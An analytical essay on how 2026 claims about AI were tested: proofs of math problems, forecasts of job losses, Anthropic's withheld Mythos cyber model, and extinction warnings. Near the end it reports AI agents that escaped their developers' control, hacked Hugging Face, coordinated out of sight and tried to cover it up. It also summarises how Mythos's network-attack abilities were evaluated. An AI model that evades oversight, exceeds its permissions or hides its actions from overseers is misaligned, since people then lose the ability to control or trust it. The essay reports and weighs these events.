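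People still have to do several things that Lean can't. Somebody has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, and four days after OpenAI's October release, nobody had confirmed this for its Lean proofs, which covered only 300 of the 719 manuscripts. Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. It would have accepted correct versions of the ten solutions that GPT-5 found in 2025, because Weil's mistake was about their age. Nor does a certificate explain anything. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports that Tao uses the phrase "proof indigestion" for the growing gap between the proofs that AI produces and those that people understand. He considers a solution finished when somebody can give a talk about it and answer questions.

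### How the sceptics updated

Bloom's correction in 2025 showed that one claim was false and that the people who made it had been careless. That was a good reason to demand stronger evidence from OpenAI the next time, but not to expect the next claim to be false, since GPT-5's failure to solve ten problems didn't show that later models would fail too. The same coverage reported Tao's view that AI was most useful for tedious tasks such as searching the literature, which was a fair description in October 2025 but out of date by the following summer.

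The day after the May announcement, Marcus called the result "clearly impressive". In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, he objected that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems its models had tried and failed to solve, so "we have a numerator but not a denominator". Tao made a similar complaint in a lecture that summer. The objection was a good one, and later work partly answered it. OpenAI's 372 results came from about 4,000 problems. By the company's count, 63% of the 372 were full solutions, or about 6% of the problems tried. That success rate is low, but over 200 solutions to open problems is still an extraordinary number.

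Marcus was less careful when he published an email from the computer scientist Cal Newport. Newport wrote that mathematicians had picked the counterexample out of a long transcript and turned it into a proof. According to Alon and colleagues, the model had produced the proof in one go, and people had then used another AI tool to improve the presentation. Bill Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *Two Erdos Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026), trusted their account and called the proof AI-generated. He also suggested that it might be "a perfect storm" of favourable conditions that would not recur for a while. Elsewhere in the post he assumed that AI would have more successes, and the October release showed that he was right.

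Scott Aaronson titled a blog post "The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis", using a phrase from the 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and others. The joke is fair to the extent that people had used the phrase to predict what language models would never do. But a proof doesn't show whether a model understands anything, or what, so that philosophical question remains open.

Bloom changed his view more usefully than anyone. He had long criticised the use of his list to measure AI's progress, because its problems vary widely in difficulty. By September 2026 he was calling the solutions to the unit distance problem and two others a "watershed moment", though he still said that many earlier ones had been minor. With Tom Adamczewski of the research group Epoch AI, he then chose 68 open conjectures whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Because he named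 them beforehand, he could not later dismiss a solved problem as easy. Five models each got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300, and had to submit their proofs in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four models solved none. Further attempts, using more than $220,000 of computing, raised GPT-6 Astra's total to five. One of the five was Problem 1, which dates from 1931 and Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem".

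## The 2026 essay "Something Big Is Happening" and the alarm about jobs

Matt Shumer posted "Something Big Is Happening" on X on 10 February 2026, and within ten days it had more than 80 million views by X's count. Shumer was 26 and ran OthersideAI, which sells an AI writing assistant. He made broad claims about the future of office work, and his main evidence was his own working week. His claims were much broader than OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which was announced three months later and could be checked by anyone with the training.

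### What Shumer claimed

Shumer (2026), in *Something Big Is Happening*, compared the moment to February 2020, when most people thought it silly to worry about a virus overseas. Five days before he posted, OpenAI and Anthropic had released new models, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. "I am no longer needed for the actual technical work of my job," he wrote. He said he would describe an app in plain English, leave his computer for four hours and come back to tens of thousands of lines of finished code. By then the AI had also opened the app, clicked through it and fixed the flaws it found. When he tested the result, he said, it was "usually perfect".

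He predicted that people in law, finance, medicine, accounting and other office work would soon have the same experience. AI developers said this would take one to five years, and he thought "less" was more likely. He repeated a forecast by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years. He argued that factory workers displaced by earlier waves of automation could retrain for office jobs, but that AI keeps improving at whatever people might retrain for.

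Shumer also cited the managing partner of a large law firm, who used AI for hours every day and expected it to do most of his work before long. Shumer's only measurements came from METR, which had found that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every four to seven months. At those rates, that length would grow three- to eightfold in a year.

His timeline soon softened. The next day, Fortune printed a shortened version of the essay, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), which replaced the guess of less than a year with "more disruption, and soon". A day later, in an interview carried in QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026), he said AI might not affect people within a year, "but at some point it will".

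### Testimony and missing error rates

Olson (2026), in *The AI panic ignores something important*, called the essay "more testimony than evidence" and found no data in its 4,783 words suggesting that AI would soon put millions of professionals out of work. Her criticism is fair, since METR's figures measure programming tasks, not jobs. Shumer's experience may also not be typical. Kahn (2026), in *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers*, observed that the most enthusiastic users of coding agents worked alone or at new AI companies, without old software or compliance departments to deal with.

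In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, Marcus called the essay "weaponized hype" and objected that Shumer gave no error rate, so "usually perfect" could mean 19 apps out of 20 or three out of five. Shumer had also left out that METR's best-known figures are for tasks that AI completes only half the time. But Marcus also complained that no AI could do every five-hour human task without error, which is an odd standard because no person could either. He conceded that something had changed recently and that users could leave the newest systems to work alone more than before. A programmer friend agreed, but thought this made the systems more dangerous, because people stop checking work that usually looks right.

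An error rate matters more when the errors are hard to find. Kahn pointed out that bad code often fails to run or fails an automatic test, and AI companies can use such tests to train their models. "There are no compilers for law," he wrote, so he expected other professions to change more slowly. His reply was the most useful because it gives a reason for the difference in pace and predicts which work AI will take over first.

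Kahn's argument about automatic checks is weaker. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, recent models had matched human experts. But the experts agreed with one another about the quality of the AI's work only 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. Kahn inferred that an automatic check might be wrong in a third of cases. By the same reasoning, a human expert would be wrong 29% of the time, and companies already rely on them.

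### Shumer's interests and his use of AI

Shumer sells AI software, and he advised readers to pay $20 a month for a chatbot and to follow him on X to learn which model was best. Marcus recalled that Shumer had once made claims about his own model that others could not reproduce. Nahman, in *The "world" according to AI pushers*, asked how a reader could tell such an essay from a sales pitch, although she thought Shumer was probably right about the latest models. Kumar checked the essay claim by claim in *Something Big Is Being Sold*. He found almost nothing false, but thought Shumer had removed context that would have made the claims less alarming.

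Other readers dismissed the essay because AI had helped write it. According to Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?*, the editor Jeffrey Bilbro called it "AI-generated word salad", and the columnist Megan McArdle replied that, if so, its success was evidence for Shumer's thesis. Shumer said he had used AI to edit the essay and to interview him, and had spent over an hour answering its first round of questions. Neither the criticism nor the replies show whether accountants will keep their jobs.

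The critics also disagreed with one another. Marcus thought Shumer had exaggerated what the models could do, while Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, thought the models' abilities were the only thing he had got right. Chilson and Frazier both work with the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation. They objected to the comparison with a pandemic because they thought frightened voters push legislators to restrict AI.

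### "Try it" as an answer

Shumer told doubters to try the tools. He recommended using the best paid model on real work for an hour a day for six months, because he thought many sceptics were judging AI by free chatbots from 2023 or 2024. This is a sensible way to find out whether AI can do a particular task, but an unreliable way to tell whether it saves time. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. A lawyer who is impressed by an AI's contract review also can't tell from it how her firm will respond.

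Shumer was less reasonable about people who thought progress was stalling. He wrote that they had not used the current models, had an incentive to play them down or were relying on old experience. He did not allow that someone could have used the current models and honestly disagreed.

Most of the replies appeared in newsletters and newspaper columns, which rarely disclose how many people read them. The nearest available comparison is Marcus's essay on Apple's puzzle paper, which he said more than 150,000 people had read. Shumer's essay had over 500 times that many views. But X counts a view when a post appears on a screen, so the number of people who read all 5,000 words must be far smaller. The popularity of Shumer's essay gave critics an audience too, and within ten days Fortune had printed both the essay and two rebuttals.

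### The Citrini scenario and the fall in share prices

On 22 February, a small firm called Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a story written as a memo from June 2028. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises the plot. AI agents replace programmers, financial advisers and middle managers, and companies spend the savings on more AI, which replaces more people. The unemployed spend less and default on their mortgages. Unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls by 38%. Citrini called it "a scenario, not a prediction" in the preface. FXStreet's *Citrini's AI doom report sees software, payment stocks tumble* (2026) reports that it had over 22 million views on X alone.

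Share prices fell the next day. Vlastelica and Ford report in *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade* that American Express and the delivery company DoorDash fell at least 6%, while Uber, Visa and Mastercard fell at least 4%. IBM fell 13%, its worst day since 2000. TheStreet Pro's *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down* names Citrini's report as the main reason for the selling.

That is too strong. On the same Monday, Anthropic announced that its programming agent could help modernise COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM's computers, and this announcement explains IBM's fall better. The author Nassim Taleb also warned of bankruptcies among software companies. Investors had been selling software shares for weeks, and Shumer had mentioned a $1 trillion loss in his essay, so neither he nor Citrini started the decline.

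The case that Citrini's scenario drove down share prices is strongest for DoorDash and the card companies. The scenario describes AI agents that would bypass them, and their shares fell on the first trading day after it appeared. But the timing doesn't establish how much of the fall Citrini caused. To estimate that, economists would have to compare these companies with similar ones that Citrini had not mentioned. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests only that this "may have been" the first market dip "partly caused" by self-published fiction.

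The Irish Times' *Wall Street’s latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026) quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who found little sound macroeconomics in Citrini's scenario, and Noah Smith, who called it a "scary bedtime story". The newspaper also pointed out that Citrini's founder was a former paramedic with no credentials as an analyst, which has no bearing on the argument.

Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a fuller rebuttal within days. It noted that job postings for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier. It argued that replacing office workers would require vastly more computing power, and that rising demand would push up the price of that power, so people would remain cheaper for some tasks. It also argued that the money saved on wages would not disappear, because the owners of AI would spend it, invest it or pay tax on it.

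This last argument counts against a collapse of the whole economy, but it is less comforting for workers, because an economy can grow while many of the people in it gain nothing. Lichtenberg gives the example of what economists call Engels' pause, a period in Britain during the late 18th and early 19th centuries when output per person grew while wages stagnated.

### What happened in software

By December 2026, Shumer's claims about software had held up fairly well. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), a comparison of forecasts about AI and occupations, dates a notable improvement in autonomous coding to early 2026, when Shumer was writing. In February, METR reported that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and in October it attributed most of a doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress to AI. Shumer was also right that progress was not stalling. But this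 evidence does not show that finished programs needed "no corrections", as Shumer said of his own.

Shumer was less convincing when he wrote that AI "gets better at everything simultaneously". In his interview, he said AI's progress in programming was about a year ahead of its progress elsewhere. The most striking results of 2026 outside software came in mathematics, where Lean can check a proof automatically, which fits Kahn's argument better than Shumer's.

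### What happened to jobs

*The Employment Situation* (2026), published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics on 4 December, shows that unemployment among graduates fell. It should have risen if AI had already replaced large numbers of office workers.

| United States | November 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Unemployment rate, graduates aged 25 and over | 2.9% | 2.4% |
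| People unemployed | 7.8 million | 6.9 million |
| People employed | 163.8 million | 163.6 million |
| Share of people aged 16 and over with a job | 59.6% | 59.3% |

The unemployment rate fell because the labour force, which counts people who have a job or are looking for one, shrank by about a million. The number of people with jobs did not rise. In *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026), the economist Bill Adams explains slow job growth by pointing to an ageing workforce and immigration, without appealing to AI. Wages grew by 3.0% over the year, the slowest pace since May 2021. These are signs of a sluggish labour market, far short of the upheaval that Shumer described. His forecast of one to five years runs until 2031, so only his guess of less than a year can be checked soon.

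The graduate figures leave out people under 25, and the best evidence for his alarm concerns them. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and his colleagues study records from the payroll company ADP, and *The Capability Transfer* (2026) gives their latest results, for November 2022 to June 2026. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by 10% in the least exposed. The researchers' estimate of the relative decline rose from 15% with data to July 2025 to 19% with data to June 2026. More experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

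This is the pattern to expect if AI does the routine tasks companies used to give to beginners. *The Capability Transfer* reports that senior postings rose while entry-level ones fell, which would explain how Citadel found more postings for software engineers while young people struggled. But most of the gap had opened before the models that impressed Shumer existed. Companies that hired too many people during the pandemic may also have cut back on beginners first, and payroll records alone cannot separate the two causes.

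Researchers also have to decide which occupations are exposed. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* compares seven sets of predictions and finds that they differ markedly. Jobs need not disappear even in an exposed occupation. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) found that AI substantially replaced workers at particular tasks but had only a modest effect on total employment, because companies that adopted it became more productive and needed more staff. Their data end in 2023, before coding agents, so the balance between these two effects may have changed since.

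Announced layoffs look more dramatic. American employers announced 692,510 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, 41% fewer than a year earlier, though cuts at technology companies rose 16%, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*, a monthly count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 of the cuts, or 21%, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) ("AI layoffs surge sixteenfold in November as restructuring reaches non-tech companies"). The cuts blamed on AI were up 160% from the same months of 2025, but still amounted to fewer than one in a thousand American jobs.

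The monthly totals vary widely, from about 1,300 in October to 20,992 in November. In Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger says that consumer-goods makers and insurers are now blaming AI too. Some of the cuts are years away. Procter & Gamble, for instance, plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. The figures are also based on the reasons employers give, and a company may prefer to blame AI for a layoff rather than admit that sales are poor.

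Olson cites a Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 executives, many of whom had laid people off because of what they expected AI to do. Only 2% said they had cut jobs because of AI they had already put to use. The survey came too early to measure any effect of Shumer's essay, but it shows that people can lose their jobs because of a forecast before anyone knows whether it is right. The Swedish payments company Klarna replaced 700 customer-service workers with AI and had to hire people again in 2025, after the quality of its service fell.

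## Claude Mythos, insiders' extinction warnings and the charge of marketing

Readers of Matt Shumer's essay had to decide whether a man who sells AI software was warning them or advertising to them. Anthropic raised the same question on a larger scale in April 2026, when it announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. Critics called the announcement a sales pitch. Some said the same in September, when a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Outside tests and eight months of security statistics now help in assessing the first warning, but the second is much harder to check.

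### A model withheld for nine weeks

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April. Its technical report gave the model's "large increase in capabilities" as the reason for not making it generally available, according to Trent's *Anthropic's Mythos*. The company instead gave access to the members of Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic reported that Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The software developer Simon Willison, who has no stake in the company, supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026).

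Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a version called Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fortune (2026) noted that the company had confidentially filed papers for a sale of shares just over a week before. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that Fable 5's safeguards send some requests to a less powerful model and notify users when they do. Anthropic gave the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 only to partners it had vetted. In October it widened access for security professionals, who must still apply for one of three tiers.

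### The case that it was marketing

People had accused AI companies of selling fear long before Mythos. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quotes the journalist Brian Merchant, who wrote about OpenAI in the Los Angeles Times that a company need not worry about scaring off customers if its product is "the fearsome power that your service promises". Marcus's *The revenge of Claude Mythos* contains a shorter version of the charge, "Scare, hype, release", a play that has supposedly been running for seven years. That would date it to 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of its model GPT-2 for fear of misuse and released it nine months later. Anthropic's Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI at the time.

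The best evidence for the charge of marketing is the timing. Rumours of a share sale were already circulating when Anthropic announced Mythos, as The Star's *Mythos AI alarm bells* (2026) pointed out that week. By late April, Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) put the company's possible value at nearly $800 billion. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* complains more broadly that AI companies issue alarming forecasts while raising money on a historic scale.

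The commercial motive is also unusually direct in cybersecurity, because a model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the company that wants to repair it. Testers got better results from Mythos the more they spent on running it. In Willison (2026), *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, the writer Drew Breunig concludes that defenders must spend more on looking for flaws than attackers will. That may well be correct, and it also gives defenders a strong reason to buy more from Anthropic.

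Anthropic's defenders can reply that the company gave up revenue by keeping its best model from most customers while OpenAI was courting them. The model was certainly worth selling. When Fable 5 came out, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked it four points above the next-best model. But the lost revenue looks small beside the share sale. Axios gives Anthropic's revenue as $30 billion, and at that annual rate nine weeks of sales come to about $5 billion. Even if Anthropic had sold nothing in those weeks, a 1% rise in a value of $800 billion would have more than compensated shareholders.

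A better reply to the charge of marketing came from people who had no reason to help Anthropic. David Sacks, an investor and adviser to President Trump, had accused the company of fear-mongering in 2025. Yet in April, The Star reported, he said the world had "no choice but to take the cyber threat associated with Mythos seriously". Outsiders were also able to test the model.

### What the British testers found

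The most important test came from Britain's AI Security Institute, which ministers had set up around the time of the Bletchley summit. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called Mythos "a step up" over earlier models in a field that was already improving fast.

The testers gave Mythos two kinds of test. The first was capture-the-flag exercises, where the goal is to find a piece of data hidden in a deliberately flawed system. Mythos solved 73% of the expert-level ones, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos completed it in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it at all. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

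Both sides could quote the results. Willison wrote that the institute had backed up Anthropic's claims. Tom Quinn, writing for the technology site DIGIT, thought the question was still open, because the institute could not tell whether Mythos could attack a well-defended system. The simulated networks had no security staff to watch for attacks or fight back. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* pointed out that Mythos scored over 85% on easier single tasks, broadly in line with rival models.

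These accounts are consistent. Mythos was not far ahead of other models at finding a single flaw, but it was much better at completing long tasks, and the institute had tested this only on weak networks. The evidence therefore gave real support to Anthropic's claim that the model was dangerous, but anyone who took the announcement to mean that no network was safe had gone beyond that evidence.

Later tests also weakened the idea that Anthropic had invented the threat. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's abilities in this field were doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February it had shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth each year. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both "substantially exceeded" even that trend, and a newer version of Mythos later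 completed all the institute's simulations. A competitor had reached a similar level within months, so the ability was real, but Anthropic could not prevent its spread by withholding one model.

### More flaws found, few repaired

Public records show the rise in reported security flaws that we would expect if AI had become very good at finding them. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reports that the year's total had passed 100,000 by the middle of November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Microsoft alone fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, October 2026). Most of the flaws already existed, and people are now finding more of them.

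Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, the same share as before, and a sceptic could point to this as reassurance. But if the share holds while the total more than doubles, the number of exploited flaws would also more than double, from fewer than 700 of last year's to about 1,400 of this year's. These figures could still change, since attackers may take months to exploit a flaw.

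VulnCheck's strongest criticism is that few of the flaws found by Mythos and other models had been fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. That makes about 4% fixed. The count undermines any suggestion that Glasswing had secured the world's software during its head start, but it does not show that the model's abilities were hype. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to confirm each report, write a repair and make sure that it breaks nothing else. A model can produce reports much faster than maintainers can deal with them, and Thomas Bloom's volunteers had the same problem with AI-written proofs.

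Attacks rose as well. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, November 2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of break-ins in the first 16 days of October, a pace of about 1,600 for the month, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, November 2026). The count covers all reported break-ins, and investigators suspect AI was used in many of them. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-assisted campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, December 2026).

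The British agency's details partly support Anthropic. AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, as the company had warned. But the attackers were using cheap open models or illegally resold access, and none of what they did was new. The agency thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. So a business that took Mythos for a publicity stunt but still installed updates promptly would have lost little by being wrong.

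### A resignation and a 10% estimate

In late July, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped its control and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta then reported break-ins by their own agents. OpenAI let outside investigators examine the first case. According to *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), they found that some 1,200 agents had taken part, had planned the break-in on message boards they had built for themselves, and had then tried to cover it up. One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The investigators' findings are evidence, but her percentage is an impression, since nobody knows how much more a full takeover would require.

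On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 28-year-old who had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his post on X, in which he wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. He had to add in the next sentence, "This is not a marketing stunt," because that charge was by then so familiar.

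Evan Hubinger, who still leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* also quotes his admission that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best.

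Lichtenberg (2026) observed in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Coxon's claim was an old one. But within two days Coxon's post had over 150 million views, nearly twice as many as Shumer's essay had after ten days. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes millions of people discovering that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of extinction. Forlini (2026), who reports on AI for Fortune, called the post "another day, another doomsday AI post" and complained that Coxon had not explained what anyone was supposed to do about it.

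### Replies from Jacobin and Pull the Plug

Richard Seymour replied in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Despite the headline, he doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger "really believe all they say in good faith". He thinks their belief works as a sales pitch because it implies that a machine able to destroy everyone must be worth a huge share of society's money, and that conscientious people had better build it before bad ones do. This is a good explanation of how someone can fear a technology and keep developing it, but it isn't evidence about whether the fear is justified.

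Seymour argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. Researchers speak of goals because it helps them predict what a model will do, but he says they then start treating those goals as real causes. He also says that a model does not persist over time. But a thermostat with a faulty sensor can overheat a house without wanting anything. And the agents that attacked Hugging Face kept a plan going by leaving one another tens of thousands of messages, so the system as a whole persisted even if no single run of the model did. His argument is a reason to avoid calling the machines malevolent, but it doesn't show that they are safe.

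Ioan Marc Jones replied for Pull the Plug, a British campaign that organises marches against AI, in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026). He complains that journalists repeated round numbers such as 10% and 20% without asking where they came from. He is right that nobody can derive Hubinger's figure from data. It is a personal judgement, and Hubinger presented it as one. Jones also writes that there is no evidence of AI improving itself, which is too strong. METR has since estimated that AI was responsible for most of a doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress, though people still direct that work.

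Jones also argues that the industry has been crying wolf for years and none of the disasters has happened. This is weak evidence against a 10% risk over ten years. Spread evenly, that risk is about 1% a year, so three years would pass without a catastrophe 97% of the time. If the true risk were ten times smaller, the figure would be 99.7%. Three years without a catastrophe therefore barely help anyone choose between the two estimates. For the same reason, Hubinger can't expect the next few years to prove him right.

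Jones is best at describing the position of an ordinary reader. When someone announces a new catastrophe, he writes, he has "no idea whether it's actually catastrophic or whether an IPO lurks around the corner" (an IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public). He regrets this because he thinks some of the danger is real, and he names rogue AI that builds bioweapons or attacks critical infrastructure, which is fairly close to what Coxon fears.

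### Why the motive doesn't settle the matter

Whether someone who warns about AI is sincere, whether the warning helps their company and whether it is correct are separate questions, and each needs its own evidence. A man who sells flood insurance may sincerely believe that your street will flood, and he earns more if you believe it too. Neither his sincerity nor his profit is evidence of how high the river will rise, which is better judged by looking at the river.

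There is good evidence that Coxon is sincere. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he gave up his equity to leave Anthropic, weeks before it publicly filed to sell shares. He also said that executives tone down their language for the press, and that he heard the same people express fear in private. If the warnings were only marketing, one would expect executives to sound alarmed in public and calm in private. He is a single witness, but he was in a position to know. His sincerity doesn't make him right about extinction, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

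The computer scientist Cal Newport changed his emphasis as the year's warnings continued. In *Dear AI Companies*, he had asked readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and that it could do nothing about this while less careful carmakers existed. He called such behaviour "doom trolling". The comparison also shows a weakness in the theory that the warnings are marketing, because a risk of fire doesn't make people want a truck. A warning that Mythos can find security flaws advertises an ability customers want, but a warning that AI may kill them advertises it only indirectly, by suggesting that it is very powerful. After the September posts, Newport believed that the researchers meant what they said, and he was appalled by them.

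Doctorow (2026), in *On the sincerity of AI bosses*, concedes that Newport makes a good case that the bosses are sincere, but thinks that believers share their boardrooms with cynics who use the scare story to sell "modestly useful utility software" to employers. He compares them with Mike Pence and Donald Trump, who governed together despite wanting different things. The comparison makes a mixed boardroom plausible, but it doesn't identify any cynics. Doctorow also gives an example of self-interested reassurance. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, started to describe AI as ordinary cloud software when some of the company's best customers began calling for a halt. Nvidia sells the chips, so it benefits from reassurance as Anthropic may benefit from alarm, and a reader who discounts every claim that helps the speaker will have to discount both.

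Frightening warnings also don't reliably bring goodwill to the company that issues them. On 18 November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026). The same organisation had written the extinction statement that Amodei signed in 2023. The signers object that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organisers also point to its decision in February to drop its promises to pause unilaterally. Some signers, such as Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, share the company's fears, while others are accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. The warnings failed as advertising with the first group, who believed what Anthropic said about the danger and concluded that it should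 not be doing this work.

### The charge that critics are in denial

Critics who dismiss warnings about AI are also accused of refusing to see what it can do and so missing real dangers. The journalist Casey Newton made this accusation in December 2024 in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. He divided critics into two camps. The first, mostly outside the industry, holds that AI "is fake and sucks". The second, which includes many people inside it, holds that AI is "real and dangerous", and Newton placed himself there. He cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users and a list of practical successes, from detecting scams to giving a paralysed patient back his voice. He thought the first camp was "staring at the floor" of AI's abilities while engineers raised the ceiling, and that people who expect a bubble to burst will not prepare for what happens if it doesn't.

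His example of a danger they were missing was cybersecurity. Amazon's security chief had reported that attempted attacks on its systems had risen from about 100 million to 750 million a day within six or seven months. This was weak evidence at the time, because the figure didn't separate out attempts that involved AI. The institute's tests and the attacks of autumn 2026 have since given much stronger support to Newton's general expectation.

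Newton's description of the critics was poor, and at least six of them replied within days. Marcus, in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, says that he sent Newton a number of notes and that the essay was online two hours later. He called some of it "dead-on" but the whole among Newton's most poorly considered. Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, went through the sceptics group by group, from cognitive scientists to teachers and artists, and concluded that none of the groups believed AI was fake. Many of the scientists think that AGI is possible, but that larger language models alone will not produce it. Stiefel, in *Weighing in on AI Hype and Risk*, made the simplest objection, that a system can work badly and also be dangerous. For example, a chatbot that invents medical advice does harm because it doesn't work.

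Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* replies that critics of new technology get no hearing until the harm is too obvious to ignore, and that some suffer severe damage to their careers. Google's treatment of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell fits this description. Anyone who calls such people complacent should at least remember that scepticism has seldom been the comfortable choice for them.

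By January 2026, critics were being accused of "denialism". After Big Think published an article on its supposed rise, Emily Bender answered with "Resistance Isn't Denialism" in the newsletter of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. She described the accusation as a new tactic by boosters to erase the work of people who resist AI. The distinction in her title is sound, since someone can oppose a motorway without denying that cars will drive on it. Mind Matters (2026) added that the word, which recalls climate denial, prejudices readers against critics before anyone has answered them. The label would be fair only for someone who claimed, for example, that AI systems never improve.

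The distinction protects Bender's politics but not her factual claims. In September, when relatives and neighbours were asking the podcast's hosts for reassurance, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) published a reading list, *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*. It quotes the 2025 book in which Bender and Hanna call the evidence for the doomers' scenarios "thin" or even "nonexistent". "Thin" is still defensible for human extinction, but "nonexistent" was hard to defend seven weeks after the first disclosure about Hugging Face, because agents that evade their developers' control are part of those scenarios, even if a small one.

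Their list includes Eryk Salvaggio's article "Models Don't Go Rogue", which disputes that OpenAI's models "escaped containment". This is a serious objection, because talk of an escape can draw attention away from the company that failed to contain its agents. Bender made the same point about Google's photo software in 2022. But a critic can hold OpenAI fully responsible and still treat the break-in as a warning about what such systems can do.

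The dispute does not divide neatly by politics. Futrelle wrote his article for The Nation, an American left-wing magazine, two days before Jacobin, also left-wing, called the same warnings a sales pitch. In February, Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* had complained that the left as a movement refused to engage seriously with AI. Some critics of the industry have since become impatient with debunking too. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* grants that there is plenty of hype, but argues that calling AI a bubble, a con or an advertisement is "dangerously inadequate" for understanding what people are already doing with it. One of its examples is the use of AI tools to pick out people to punish for something they have said. The harm there begins when an official acts on the result, whether or not the software works well.

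## How claims and counter-claims were used in the fight over US AI law

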